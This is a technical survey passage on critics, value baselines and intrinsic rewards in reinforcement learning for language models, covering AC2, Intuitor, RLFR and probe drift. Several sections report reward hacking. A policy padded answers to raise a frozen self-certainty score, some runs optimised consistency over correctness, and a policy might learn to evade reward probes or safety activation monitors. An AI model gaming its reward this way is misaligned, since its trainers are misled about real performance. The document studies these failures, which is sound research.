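With λ = 0, the critic must recognise whether the latest piece of text made success more or less likely. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with PPO. They took nine points along each response, sampled 128 continuations from each point to estimate its true value, and checked whether the critic correctly predicted a rise or fall between neighbouring points. The critic did no better than chance: it was right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last.

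Their alternative critic builds up its prediction as the response goes on. By Bayes' rule, a token changes the log-odds of success by

log(P(token | success) / P(token | failure))

where both probabilities also depend on the text so far. The critic outputs one number per token, adds them up and converts the total into a probability. On responses from a single fixed policy, this raised the accuracy for rises and falls from 50.7% to 52.7%. In full training runs the lead over the ordinary critic was 3.9 to 6.8 percentage points at the last four checkpoints. The average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.5% to 45.9%, but with λ = 1, where the critic is only a baseline. In a separate comparison with λ = 0 over longer segments, the new critic also gave better results than the ordinary one.

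Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, show that even a little bootstrapping can destabilise training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already sometimes solve. Training was stable with λ = 1 and unstable with λ = 0.99. One cause was that the critic could predict values outside the possible range of scores. If it predicts 1.1 for a response that passes, even the plain baseline formula gives the response a negative advantage. Restricting predictions to between 0 and 1 stabilised the run.

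Another problem was that the critic was trained partly on its own earlier predictions. It soon explained almost all the variance in its training target while policy training was still unstable. Using the real final score as the target improved training, even though the policy updates still used λ = 0.99. A critic's agreement with targets based partly on its own predictions is therefore poor evidence that it is accurate.

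Results like these explain why *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) advises against low values of λ for language models and uses λ = 1 throughout. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes bootstrapped credit assignment as largely unexplored in this field.

### Trusting the critic one problem at a time

In *Trust the Critic More*, Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026) use λ = 0 anyway, but only on problems where the critic has recently been accurate. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on about 5,200 olympiad proof problems. Their method, Actor-Critic with Action Chunking (AC2), assigns credit to chunks of up to 10,000 tokens, a fifth of the maximum response length.

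The critic is the policy itself, with the same weights and a different prompt. Given the problem and the partial proof, it must immediately predict how much credit the attempt will earn if continued, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If the policy has solved the problem before, the prompt also includes that solution as a reference. The reference made the critic more accurate at all four checkpoints that Wen and colleagues tested.

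Each training step works as follows:

1. Write one complete response to each of 192 new problems and store them. The store holds the latest 256 responses, right or wrong.
2. Take stored responses to 192 problems and cut each at a random multiple of 10,000 tokens, to give a prefix.
3. Sample 16 continuations of each prefix. If the problem is "ready", stop after 10,000 new tokens. Otherwise, continue to the end.
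4. Give finished continuations their real score and unfinished ones the critic's estimate. Each continuation's advantage is its score minus the group average.
5. Update the policy on the new text, and train the critic to predict the group average from the prefix.

Suppose the critic estimates the values of four continuations of a ready problem as 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Their advantages are +0.2, 0, 0 and −0.2, and the critic's new target for the prefix is the average estimate, 0.4. The calculation uses no real score. Averaging is reasonable because a prefix's true value is the average value of its continuations, and averaging reduces independent errors. However, an error shared by all the continuations remains in the target in full.

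A problem becomes ready when three conditions hold. The critic's average error over all prefixes in the last five steps must be below 0.20, its error the last time this problem came up must be below 0.18, and the policy must have solved the problem at least once. The third condition matters because a critic can be perfectly accurate on an unsolved problem by always predicting zero, and those predictions can't show which continuation is better. A bug kept this condition inactive until step 42 of the main run.

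AC2 still runs every continuation to the end for a quarter of the ready problems sampled at each step. These audits measure the critic's error against real scores and provide real targets for training the critic. By step 200, about 70% of the sampled problems were ready, but excluding the audited ones left only about half of the prefixes eligible for early stopping.

The readiness test has two weaknesses. First, once a problem is ready, it stays ready, whatever later audits find. Second, the average error in the first condition includes ready problems outside the audits, where the "outcome" is mostly the critic's own estimates. As more problems become ready, this average increasingly measures whether the critic's estimates agree with each other. Qi and colleagues found the same flaw in their explained-variance figures.

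### What AC2 achieved

The test was IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-level proof problems.

| Method | Highest score reported |
|---|---|
| AC2 | 20.57% |
| AC2 without audits | 18.66% |
| GRPO | 18.50% |
| AC2 with starting prefixes refreshed every ten steps | 17.90% |
| AC2 with 2,000-token chunks | 16.62% |

AC2 passed GRPO's peak after 90 steps, while GRPO took 120 to reach it, and AC2 used 2.5 times less decoding compute. The compute figure counts only the text the policy generates, not the critic's and judge's calls or the parameter updates, so the saving in total compute may be smaller. A version of GRPO that also started from stored prefixes fell well behind AC2 for the same compute, so starting from them does not explain the gain. When only the best of 16 attempts at each problem counted, AC2 and GRPO levelled off at roughly the same score, so AC2 seems to have made the policy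 more reliable without letting it solve many more problems.

Testing each problem separately appears to be important. Wen and colleagues compared two runs without audits or groups of continuations. One run treated every problem as ready once the average error was low enough, and it scored 13.10% at step 40. The other kept the per-problem test and scored 15.33%, with only 18% of sampled problems ready. The runs also had different starting points, since the first branched off from the main run at step 20 and the second started from the original model.

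The poor result with 2,000-token chunks would make sense if short chunks change the true value less while the critic's error stays about the same size. That run also cut its prefixes at finer intervals, which could have contributed.

### How accurate was the critic?

At step 80, Wen and colleagues took one prefix from each of 256 ready problems and ran sixteen continuations of each to the end. The critic's prediction for a single prefix differed from the mean real score by 0.211 on average. The group average that AC2 uses as a target was off by 0.065.

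The second figure makes the critic look more accurate than it is, because in 91 of the groups every continuation finished within the 10,000-token limit, so the "estimate" was the real score and the error was zero. In the 67 groups where the critic scored every continuation, the error was 0.106. This is still half the error for single prefixes, partly because averaging cancels some errors and perhaps also because a longer partial proof is easier to judge.

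The error of 0.211 is also above 0.18, the threshold each of these problems had to fall below to become ready. This may be the selection effect again. When a problem passes on a single noisy measurement, the measured error is often too low, so the next measurement will tend to be higher. The policy may also have changed since the test.

Errors in the critic's prediction for a single prefix do little harm in AC2. A variant that used this prediction as the baseline, with one continuation per prefix, did about as well as AC2. Errors at the end of a chunk matter more because they determine which continuations training reinforces. The critic-based advantages correlated at 0.388 with advantages based on each continuation's real outcome. Even a perfect critic would have a correlation below 1, because a promising partial proof can still fail. But some of these groups included finished continuations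 with real scores, which raises the correlation.

The critic's group estimates went from too high to too low during training. On average, they were 0.112 too high at step 40, 0.008 too high at step 57, 0.031 too low at step 80 and 0.041 too low at step 160. If the policy were learning to exploit the critic, the estimates should have become increasingly too high, so this is fairly good evidence against widespread exploitation during this run, although an average can hide a few kinds of overrated response. The bug fix at step 42 may explain some of the sharp improvement after step 40, but the sampled problems also differed between checkpoints.

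Even a uniform error can distort learning when only some of a group's continuations have finished. If the critic overrates every partial proof by 0.2 and half the group has finished, each unfinished continuation gains 0.1 and each finished one loses 0.1. In such mixed groups, the critic's estimates were on average 0.169 too high at step 40 and 0.070 too low at step 80. These errors would have favoured longer proofs early in training and shorter ones later.

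### The verifier was also a language model

No program can check these proofs, so a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, graded them from 0 to 7. During training, this model graded without a reference solution or a marking scheme. The critic was therefore learning to predict another model's grades, and its own errors add to the errors in those grades.

The judge's mistakes can also spread through the references. AC2 stores a proof as the reference for its problem if the judge gives it at least six points, and never replaces it. The critic could therefore end up assessing every later attempt against a persuasive but flawed proof. The accuracy figures above would not reveal this, because they are all measured against the judge's scores.

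The benchmark scores are better evidence of real progress because the same judge had a correct solution and a marking scheme for each problem, which makes a false proof harder to pass. Learning to exploit the judge when it lacked these materials would probably not have raised the benchmark scores by as much, but any errors the judge misses even with a solution would affect both kinds of grading.

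### When relying on the critic pays

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. The critics were separate networks with access to information hidden from the policy, such as reference answers, but the trade-off the paper describes applies to any critic.

They describe an update method by two numbers. Its alignment, c, is the cosine of the angle between its average update and the true gradient, so 1 means the right direction. Its noise scale, ν, is the variance of the update from one rollout divided by the squared length of the average update. With a batch of B rollouts, the expected cosine between the actual update and the true gradient is roughly

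c / √(1 + ν/B)

A larger batch reduces the effect of noise but cannot raise the result above c. Suppose a bootstrapped method has c = 0.8 and ν = 200, and a method that uses only real scores has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. The bootstrapped method is ahead with 100 rollouts (0.46 against 0.30) but behind with 10,000 (0.79 against 0.95). The two methods are equal at about 1,200 rollouts.

Wei and colleagues varied reliance on the critic by adjusting λ to the length of the response, so that the real score kept a chosen minimum weight at the first step. The table shows the smallest batch size at which GRPO matched or beat PPO and continued to do so at every larger size tested. HalfCheetah is a simulated running robot that takes 25 actions per attempt in this test. The terminal agents carry out tasks by typing commands.

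| Minimum weight on the real score | Mathematics | HalfCheetah | Terminal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | GRPO leads from 1,024 | GRPO leads from 4,096 | not tested |
| 14% | tie from 1,024 | tie from 16,384 | tie at 2,048 |
| 51% | tie from 256 | PPO still leads at 16,384 | tie at 2,048 |

In mathematics and HalfCheetah, relying heavily on the critic was a clear disadvantage once batches were large. In longer tasks, this disadvantage appeared only at larger batch sizes. In a pendulum-balancing task, GRPO led the setting that relied most on the critic from a batch size of 4 when attempts lasted 5 actions, from 256 at 25 actions, and only at 65,536 at 200 actions. A longer attempt spreads one final score over more decisions, so the real score is a noisier guide to each decision.

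The critic also affects how much compute training needs. For terminal agents, PPO with batches of 128 scored about as well as GRPO with batches of 512, and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours compared with 342. Preparing the critic took about 50 more GPU-hours. The PPO runs shared this preparation, but even a single run that included all of it would have used less compute than GRPO. At a batch size of 2,048, the methods tied, and GRPO used 18% to 29% less compute.

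These results are stronger evidence for using a critic than for replacing the final reward with one. In the control tasks, PPO with λ = 1, which uses the critic as a baseline without bootstrapping, scored within 0.004 (on a scale from 0 to 1) of the version that kept at least 51% of the weight on the real score. Most of the benefit in those tasks therefore came from the baseline.

However, all of those PPO runs generated every rollout to the end, so they did not get AC2's main saving. AC2 beat GRPO while sampling 3,072 continuations per step, well above the batch size at which heavy reliance on the critic fell behind GRPO in mathematics. This may be because its responses could be about twelve times as long as those in the mathematics runs, which should favour a critic, and because its readiness test excludes many of the problems where the critic does badly. Running AC2 at several batch sizes,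 with and without that test, would help to show which matters more.

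## The model's own confidence or features as the reward

Even AC2 regularly compares its critic with a judge's grades, but other methods use no outside score during training and train the policy to maximise an internal critic's output, u(x, y). The objective is E[u(x, y)] instead of E[R(x, y)], so if u stops tracking correctness, nothing in training corrects the policy. These methods are attractive because many tasks have no answer key or test suite. Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself, or for being confident, has often produced quick gains followed by a collapse. Rewards from a probe fitted to outside labels held up better in one large experiment.

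### Rewarding agreement

One internal critic is a vote among the policy's own answers. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, uses such a vote to train on questions without known answers. For each question, the policy writes N responses with final answers a₁, …, a_N. The most common answer becomes the label, and each response earns a reward for matching it. *TTVS* (2026), which builds on the method, writes this as

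y\* = argmax_a Σ 1[aᵢ = a]

rᵢ = 1 if aᵢ = y\*, and 0 otherwise

The sum counts the votes for answer a. The answer with the most votes wins, even if it gets less than half of them. *TTRL* collects 64 votes per question and trains on 32 of the responses.

Whether this helps depends on whether the policy's most likely answer is correct. Suppose the policy gives the right answer to question A 40% of the time and the most common wrong answer 35% of the time. On question B, the figures are 30% and 45%. If each round of training doubles the weight of the most likely answer relative to all the others, the probabilities change as follows.

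| Rounds of training | A: right answer | A: leading wrong answer | B: right answer | B: leading wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 30% | 45% |
| 1 | 57% | 25% | 21% | 62% |
| 2 | 73% | 16% | 13% | 77% |
| 3 | 84% | 9% | 7% | 87% |

The average reward rises on both questions, from 0.40 to 0.84 on A and from 0.45 to 0.87 on B, even though the policy is getting worse at B.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a wrong answer can also win by chance when the sample is small. With 64 votes, the right answer wins on question A only about 68% of the time, if every other answer is rare and ties count as half a win. More votes would fix this on A, but on B they would make the wrong answer more likely to win.

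If training affected each question separately, the policy could at best learn to give the starting model's most common answer every time. However, training on one question can also affect answers to others. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that training on even incorrect majority votes can improve reasoning.

Training on majority-vote labels can work as well as training on true answers for a while. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. Its score on MATH500 rose from 54.4% to 63.6% with either majority-vote labels or the real answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) also found early gains comparable to training on true answers, but the models then began to optimise consistency instead of correctness. *Co-rewarding* (2025) attributes such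 failures to taking the reward from the policy itself, since a policy that always gives the same wrong answer gets the maximum reward. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "extinction window" for the period when the right answer loses its majority and the reward stops being reliable.

### Rewarding certainty

Voting requires answers that a program can compare, which is difficult when the answers are themselves programs. Zhao and colleagues' main method, Intuitor, rewards self-certainty instead:

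self-certainty(y | x) = (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ) = −(1/(T|V|)) Σₜ Σᵥ log(|V| pₜ(v))

Here T is the number of tokens in the response, |V| is the vocabulary size, and pₜ(v) is the probability the policy gives token v at position t. KL(U ‖ pₜ) measures how far pₜ is from the uniform distribution U. It is zero when all tokens are equally likely and grows without limit as the probability of any token approaches zero.

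With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a self-certainty of 0.43, while 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01 give 1.27. A policy split evenly between two tokens can therefore score higher than one that strongly favours a single token, because the measure mostly reflects how little probability the policy gives to the rest of the vocabulary. It doesn't depend on which token the policy chose or whether the answer is right.

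Intuitor samples seven responses per problem and uses the model's self-certainty in each response in place of the verifier's score in GRPO. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-3B after training on MATH. LiveCodeBench tests whether a model can write programs, and CRUXEval-O tests whether it can predict a program's output.

| Reward | MATH500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
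| Before training | 54.4% | 67.3% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| True answers | 63.6% | 82.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 63.6% | 82.0% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 61.2% | 79.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

In mathematics, Intuitor did nearly as well as training on true answers, and it did better on code, which was not in its training data. After only ten updates, it scored 61.8% on MATH500 and 81.1% on GSM8K, slightly above its final results. Training on true answers reached 59.6% on MATH500 after ten updates but kept improving. This suggests that rewarding self-certainty quickly brought out mathematical abilities the model already had but added little after that.

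### Certainty without correctness

A policy can become more certain in two ways: by writing different text, or by predicting the same text more sharply. Both appear in the full gradient of the average reward:

∇E[u] = E[u ∇log π(y | x)] + E[∇u(x, y)]

Intuitor uses only the first term, which makes high-certainty responses more likely. Zhao and colleagues also tried the second term by using self-certainty directly as a loss. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. This loss sharpens the model's predictions on every sampled response, whether or not the response is correct.

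A fixed scorer removes the second route, because updating the policy can't change the score of a given text. Zhao and colleagues measured self-certainty with a frozen copy of the starting model. Around update 100, the policy learned to append an extra, already solved problem to its answer. Responses suddenly became longer and accuracy collapsed. Self-certainty is an average over tokens, so predictable padding raises it. If a 500-token solution averages 20 and the policy adds 500 tokens that average 30, the score rises to 25 although the solution is no better.

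Training stayed stable in the run where the scorer changed with the policy, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that updating the scorer prevents this kind of exploitation. Their experiments with a larger model cast some doubt on that. Qwen2.5-7B tended to solve the given problem and then start an unrelated one, and the original Intuitor recipe made this worse even though it updated the scorer. The researchers had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and sample more responses to stabilise training.

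### When accuracy turns

*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested self-certainty and two entropy-based rewards by training Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on MATH. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined, sometimes below its starting level. Some runs ended with a sudden, drastic drop in response length. Qwen2.5-Math, however, kept improving throughout training. Models already tuned to follow instructions gained little.

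According to Zhang and colleagues, most of the early gain came from following the requested format better, with only a small improvement in reasoning. All three rewards also reduce the policy's entropy, meaning that it spreads probability over fewer tokens. For a simplified policy with a separate adjustable score θ for each token a in each context s, one update changes the entropy by approximately

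H_new − H_old ≈ −Cov(log π(a | s), Δθ(s, a))

where Δθ is the change in the token's score. Suppose the response is a single token and the reward is its log-probability. An update that raises each score in proportion to the reward then makes the covariance positive, so entropy falls unless all the tokens are equally likely. This happens whether or not the likely tokens are correct. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often come where the model is uncertain, became rarer during training, and Zhang and colleagues link their loss to the later decline in reasoning.

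The pattern is similar in programming. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares four certainty rewards on LiveCodeBench. The model was a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, trained on 6,753 programming problems with 16 rollouts per problem.

| Reward | Highest accuracy | Later accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.2%, near step 50 | 9.3%, step 200 |
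| Low token entropy | 16.6%, near step 30 | 13.9%, step 160 |
| High log-probability of the response | 15.1%, near step 50 | 13.9%, step 170 |
| Large gap between the two likeliest tokens | 15.0%, near step 40 | 13.3%, step 150 |

GRPO with real tests reached 15.4% at step 100, so the certainty rewards were competitive only early on. By then, the certainty rewards had shortened responses from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049. In the longer runs, every certainty reward except self-certainty ended with responses of about 8,000 tokens, close to the limit.

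More rollouts did not prevent the collapse. Self-certainty rose faster with 16 rollouts per problem than with 8 or 12. The runs with 8 and 12 still had accuracy above 14% after 70 to 80 steps, but they stopped much earlier than the run with 16, so the final scores are not directly comparable. As with a biased critic, more rollouts reduce the noise in the update but not the error in the reward.

A KL penalty for moving away from the starting model slowed the decline, but the self-certainty run still fell from a peak of 15.0% to 13.0% by step 80, with responses of about 1,460 tokens. Raising the sampling temperature did not help. Making three passes over each batch brought the self-certainty run down to 9.2% by step 103, whereas the same change raised the peak to 17.8% for GRPO, whose reward came from real tests.

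By step 105, the self-certainty policy was more confident in both right and wrong programs, and its confidence distinguished them less well than the GRPO-trained model's did. On MATH500, by contrast, Zhao and colleagues had found that Intuitor's confidence best separated right answers from wrong ones. Certainty can therefore become much less informative in one run but remain informative in another.

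If self-certainty training stops early, the model can still learn well from a real verifier. Jin and colleagues continued training with GRPO for 40 steps from several self-certainty checkpoints. The run from step 50 reached 15.1%, about the same as GRPO from scratch, but the run from step 105 reached only 12.0%. By then, the policy had lost much of the variety that reinforcement learning needs to find better responses.

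Small datasets only partly protect against collapse. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* reports that they prevent it and proposes training on the test questions themselves as a safe use of internal rewards. When Jin and colleagues trained on 279 LiveCodeBench test problems, the decline was slower, but the model rewarded for self-certainty still fell from 16% to 10% accuracy on those problems.

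### A selective version of certainty

In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the useful part of the certainty signal. They found that in Intuitor runs on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, self-certainty rose while accuracy on MATH validation problems fell to zero. Zhao and colleagues had reported steady gains on the same Llama model, so the result evidently depends on the training settings.

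Averaging certainty over a whole response can hide which tokens it comes from. Rewarding only the most certain 10% of tokens produced fast gains and a large decline later, while rewarding only the least certain 10% preserved more of the early improvement. Lu and colleagues' method, Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), therefore sorts each response's tokens by certainty and compares responses in several windows along that ranking. A response beats another if its certainty is higher in enough windows, and it gets a reward of 1 if it beats at least three-quarters of the others. SIF excludes responses below a minimum length from the update.

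The table gives the average accuracy on 12 mathematics and science benchmarks after training on MATH.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.0% | 39.2% | 24.7% |
| Intuitor, best checkpoint | 34.5% | 43.5% | 24.9% |
| TTRL, best checkpoint | 35.6% | 43.7% | 27.1% |
| SIF, best checkpoint | 39.1% | 46.6% | 26.9% |
| SIF, final checkpoint | 39.2% | 45.3% | 26.2% |
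| GRPO with true answers, best checkpoint | 36.1% | 43.8% | 27.6% |

SIF's final checkpoint beat Intuitor's best one on all three models, by 4.7 points on Qwen2.5-Math. SIF itself declined by only 1.3 points on Qwen3 and 0.7 on Llama. A few very certain passages are no longer enough to earn the reward, and the length limit removes the benefit of ever shorter answers.

SIF's lead over GRPO on the Qwen models calls for a more cautious interpretation. The SIF reward contains no direct information about correctness, so much of its advantage over training on true answers may come from shared settings that suited SIF better. Qwen2.5-Math is also the model that kept improving in *No Free Lunch* without any such repair. On Llama, SIF finished behind both GRPO and TTRL.

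### Features as rewards

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used a probe trained with outside labels to reduce hallucinations (false claims that a model presents as fact). Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR), trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to reconsider doubtful claims in its long answers.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, first labelled about 5 million claims in Gemma's answers. Prasad and colleagues then trained one probe to locate claims in the text and another to predict which were false. When the second probe flags a claim, the policy must maintain, correct or retract it. Two further probes, trained on about 630,000 graded attempts, estimate whether a correction or retraction resolves the error. Their output is the main part of the reward:

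r = g(h₀(x, y))

Here g is the probe and h₀ denotes the activations of the frozen starting model as it reads the policy's text. For a given text, h₀ does not depend on the policy's parameters, so the policy can raise its reward only by writing different text. A probe on the policy's own activations would be less secure, because training could change those activations, and therefore the score, without changing the text.

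The reward also includes checks on the text. An illegible or overlong response scores −0.2, and one that is too vague scores zero. Retractions score at most 0.65 because they are easier than corrections. Even so, by step 60 the policy was successfully retracting about half of the false claims the probe had flagged and correcting fewer than 3%. An adjustable penalty on retractions then shifted it back towards corrections.

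After 360 steps, the whole system had reduced hallucinations by 58%. The table shows the breakdown, averaged over three runs and using the best of 32 attempts at each correction or retraction.

| Stage | False claims per answer | Share of the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained policy writing without interruption | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Corrections and retractions inserted as the policy writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
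| After subtracting resolved claims and adding new errors | 7.4 | 13 points |

The largest part of the reduction comes from placing corrections in the answer, which makes the policy more careful in what it writes next. Much of the reduction requires no reinforcement learning. The starting model achieved about 31% with the same detector and its own inserted corrections. Fine-tuning it on the labelled examples raised this to 39% in a single run, so training against the probes produced a further reduction that imitation did not.

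Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost $3,818, compared with $344,064 for Gemini with web search, a 90-fold saving. This comparison leaves out the cost of the labels needed to train the probes. At the same search price, the labels would cost roughly $58,000, which covers checking each claim twice in batches of ten and grading the attempts. Including this cost would reduce the saving on a single run to between five- and sixfold, although later runs could reuse the labels.

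### Looking for exploitation

Prasad and colleagues checked for several ways the policy could have improved its score without becoming more accurate. When it wrote without interruption, it made about as many claims as before training, averaging 63.4 per answer compared with 63.6. In a blind comparison of 999 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained policy's answer 50.9% of the time. When they inserted corrections, the number of claims fell to about 59, but that drop is far too small to explain the overall reduction.

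They also used the reward probes to choose among 32 attempts, reading either the frozen model's activations or the trained policy's. The chosen attempts resolved about 55% of the caught hallucinations in both cases. This is good evidence that training had not distorted the features the probes rely on, but some text could still mislead the probes equally on both models.

The final results address that possibility because they are based on Gemini's grades, not the probes' scores. But Gemini also supplied the probes' training labels, so a consistent error by Gemini could raise both the reward and the measured result. Prasad and colleagues checked over 500 examples by hand with independent web searches, which reduces this concern but doesn't measure how many such errors remain.

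Their full results show that training made the model worse at defending true claims. When the detector wrongly flagged a true claim, the starting model maintained it about 37% of the time, while the trained model almost never did, because maintaining a claim always earned zero reward. There was only about one false alarm per answer, and the 58% figure already subtracts the resulting errors, but a less precise detector would make this problem much worse.

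### Labels, the reader and training length

Freezing the reader can't fully explain RLFR's success, since a policy exploited frozen self-certainty within about 100 updates. The outside labels probably matter more. Prasad and colleagues used them to train probes to separate successful corrections from failed ones, whereas self-certainty was never trained to predict correctness. Asking Gemma to grade its own corrections in words also worked poorly. Using those grades to choose among 256 attempts resolved 22% of caught hallucinations, compared with 34% for the probes. In an earlier version of the project, a policy trained on Gemma's grades hallucinated more than before.

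Certainty can also help as a small part of a reward based mainly on labels. In *Know When to Explore*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) kept the verifier's score and added a small term that encouraged certainty on problems the policy solved more than 60% of the time and discouraged it on harder ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, the method scored 2.9 points above GRPO on the 2024 AIME problems and 1.3 points above it on the 2025 problems.

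When training uses no labels, the main protection is to stop early, but choosing when to stop usually requires labels too. In their comparison, Lu and colleagues define the best checkpoints of Intuitor and TTRL as those with the highest accuracy on validation problems with known answers. A small labelled set may be enough, because it only has to show when accuracy starts to fall.

RLFR ran for 360 steps, well past the point where certainty rewards usually began to fail, so short training alone does not explain the difference. But the experiments also used different tasks, models and batch sizes, and RLFR's checks on length and content would have blocked the padding that exploited the frozen self-certainty reward. Prasad and colleagues consider it plausible that the policy would learn to evade the probes with further training.

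## How a critic goes out of date as the policy changes

Self-certainty failed as a reward because training pushed the policy to raise it. A critic can also lose accuracy without that pressure, because the policy it describes has changed. The probe in POISE, for example, only sets the baseline, so training does not, on average, push the policy to distort the probe's predictions. The probe could still become less accurate during training if it were not refitted.

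### Three causes of drift

A probe g reads the hidden state h_θ(x, y) and predicts the value of the prompt, V_θ(x). Its average error on that prompt is

E[|g(h_θ(x, y)) − V_θ(x)|], with y drawn from π_θ

The policy's parameters, θ, affect this error through the value, the activations, and the policy's responses. A change in any of these three can make a fixed probe wrong.

In the simplest case, a critic goes out of date because the policy's pass rate changes. If the pass rate on the second-largest-number task rises from 0.3 to 0.7, a probe that still predicts 0.3 underestimates it by 0.4.

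Training can change a model's activations even when the pass rate stays the same. Suppose the hidden state is just two numbers, (1, 0) when success is likely and (−1, 0) when failure is likely. A probe that computes 0.5 + 0.4h₁, where h₁ is the first number, predicts success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If training rotates the activations by 60 degrees, the same probe predicts 0.7 and 0.3. After a 90-degree rotation it predicts 0.5 in both cases, although the two states are still the same distance apart.

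The policy may also start writing responses unlike those in the probe's training data. Suppose every early solution sorted the list, and the probe learned to tell sorting with duplicates from sorting without them. If the policy later scans the list once, tracking the two largest values, the probe's training doesn't determine what it will predict.

Running old responses through the new model helps separate these causes. If the probe's scores for the same text have changed, so have the activations. If those scores are unchanged but the probe misjudges new text, the new responses are the more likely cause.

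### Following a moving pass rate

Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, follow each prompt's pass rate without a probe or critic network. They store two running counts per prompt, α for passes and β for failures, and use α/(α + β) as the baseline. Before adding a new score r, which is 1 or 0, they shrink both counts:

α ← ρα + r

β ← ρβ + (1 − r)

ρ = 2^(−D/D_half)

Here D is the KL divergence between the current policy and the one that last attempted the prompt, and D_half is the divergence at which old results lose half their weight. Suppose α is 3 and β is 7, so the baseline is 0.30. If the policy then passes, the baseline rises to 0.36 when the policy has not changed since its last attempt, and to 0.42 when ρ is 0.5.

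Faster forgetting makes the estimate noisier. If the true pass rate jumps from 0.3 to 0.7 and ρ stays at 0.9, the estimate takes about seven attempts to close half the gap, and once it settles it fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.11. With ρ at 0.5, a single attempt closes half the gap on average, but the standard deviation rises to 0.26.

Seven attempts at a prompt can take a long time to accumulate when the dataset is large. Choi and colleagues trained on 92,000 prompts, with at most two passes through them. They object that Xu and Ding's tracker has no information about a prompt until the policy has attempted it, so it needs many rollouts in advance. A probe can use results on one prompt to improve its predictions for others.

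*V0* (2026) instead gives a separate value model a list of prompts the policy has attempted and the scores the policy received. When the policy improves, the list changes, so the value model's predictions change without retraining. However, the value model can learn to estimate only the policy's overall strength and ignore how the policy interacts with the particular prompt. It can also be wrong about unfamiliar prompts, so *V0.5* (2026) combines its prediction with the scores of fresh rollouts and samples more rollouts when the two conflict.

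A probe that reads the policy's own activations may track some of the policy's improvement without being refitted. If it has learned that uncertainty predicts failure, it will predict higher chances of success as the policy becomes more certain. But certainty can rise faster than accuracy, as it did when Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, and a frozen probe would then overestimate the policy's accuracy.

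### When the activations move

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B after several kinds of change to the models. The probes read the last token of a prompt and were meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations or personal information, or to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe. None of the updates rewarded the models for changing the probes' scores.

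| Change to the model | Median change in AUC | Cases losing at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the weights in 8 or 4 bits | −0.002 | 1.5% |
| Fine-tuning with an adapter | −0.037 | 43.3% |
| Fine-tuning an adapter on a 4-bit model | −0.057 | 53.8% |

Fitting new probes to the updated models' activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC across 42 checks, so most of the information was still there, but the old probes no longer decoded it correctly. In a smaller comparison, probes applied to responses lost 0.082 AUC, while those applied to prompts lost 0.030. Critics such as POISE's may therefore be more likely to go out of date, because they get much of their accuracy from the response.

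Even a small update to the policy can put a critic out of date. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 256 examples about refusing requests lowered the performance of standard probes by 8.1 points.

Duan also repaired old probes without using any labels. The method runs the same text through the old and new models, then fits a map A that turns each new activation into an approximation of the old one:

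A h_new ≈ h_old

The old probe then reads A h_new. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it. A repair had to recover only half the lost AUC or bring the AUC above 0.70, which is a lenient standard, but the recovery was often nearly complete. For personal information, the repaired probes had AUCs of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found more severe drift and a similar remedy. When small language models continued their ordinary training, the accuracy of frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps. A map fitted without labels restored the probes' performance in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance, so the change was more complicated than in the two-number example.

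This repair is less suitable for a critic that estimates value, because the map learns to reproduce the old model's activations on the same text. If part of the change in activations reflects the policy's greater ability, the map will tend to remove that part too, and the repaired probe will predict the old policy's pass rate. A detector of personal information does not have this problem, because whether a text contains someone's address does not depend on the model's ability.

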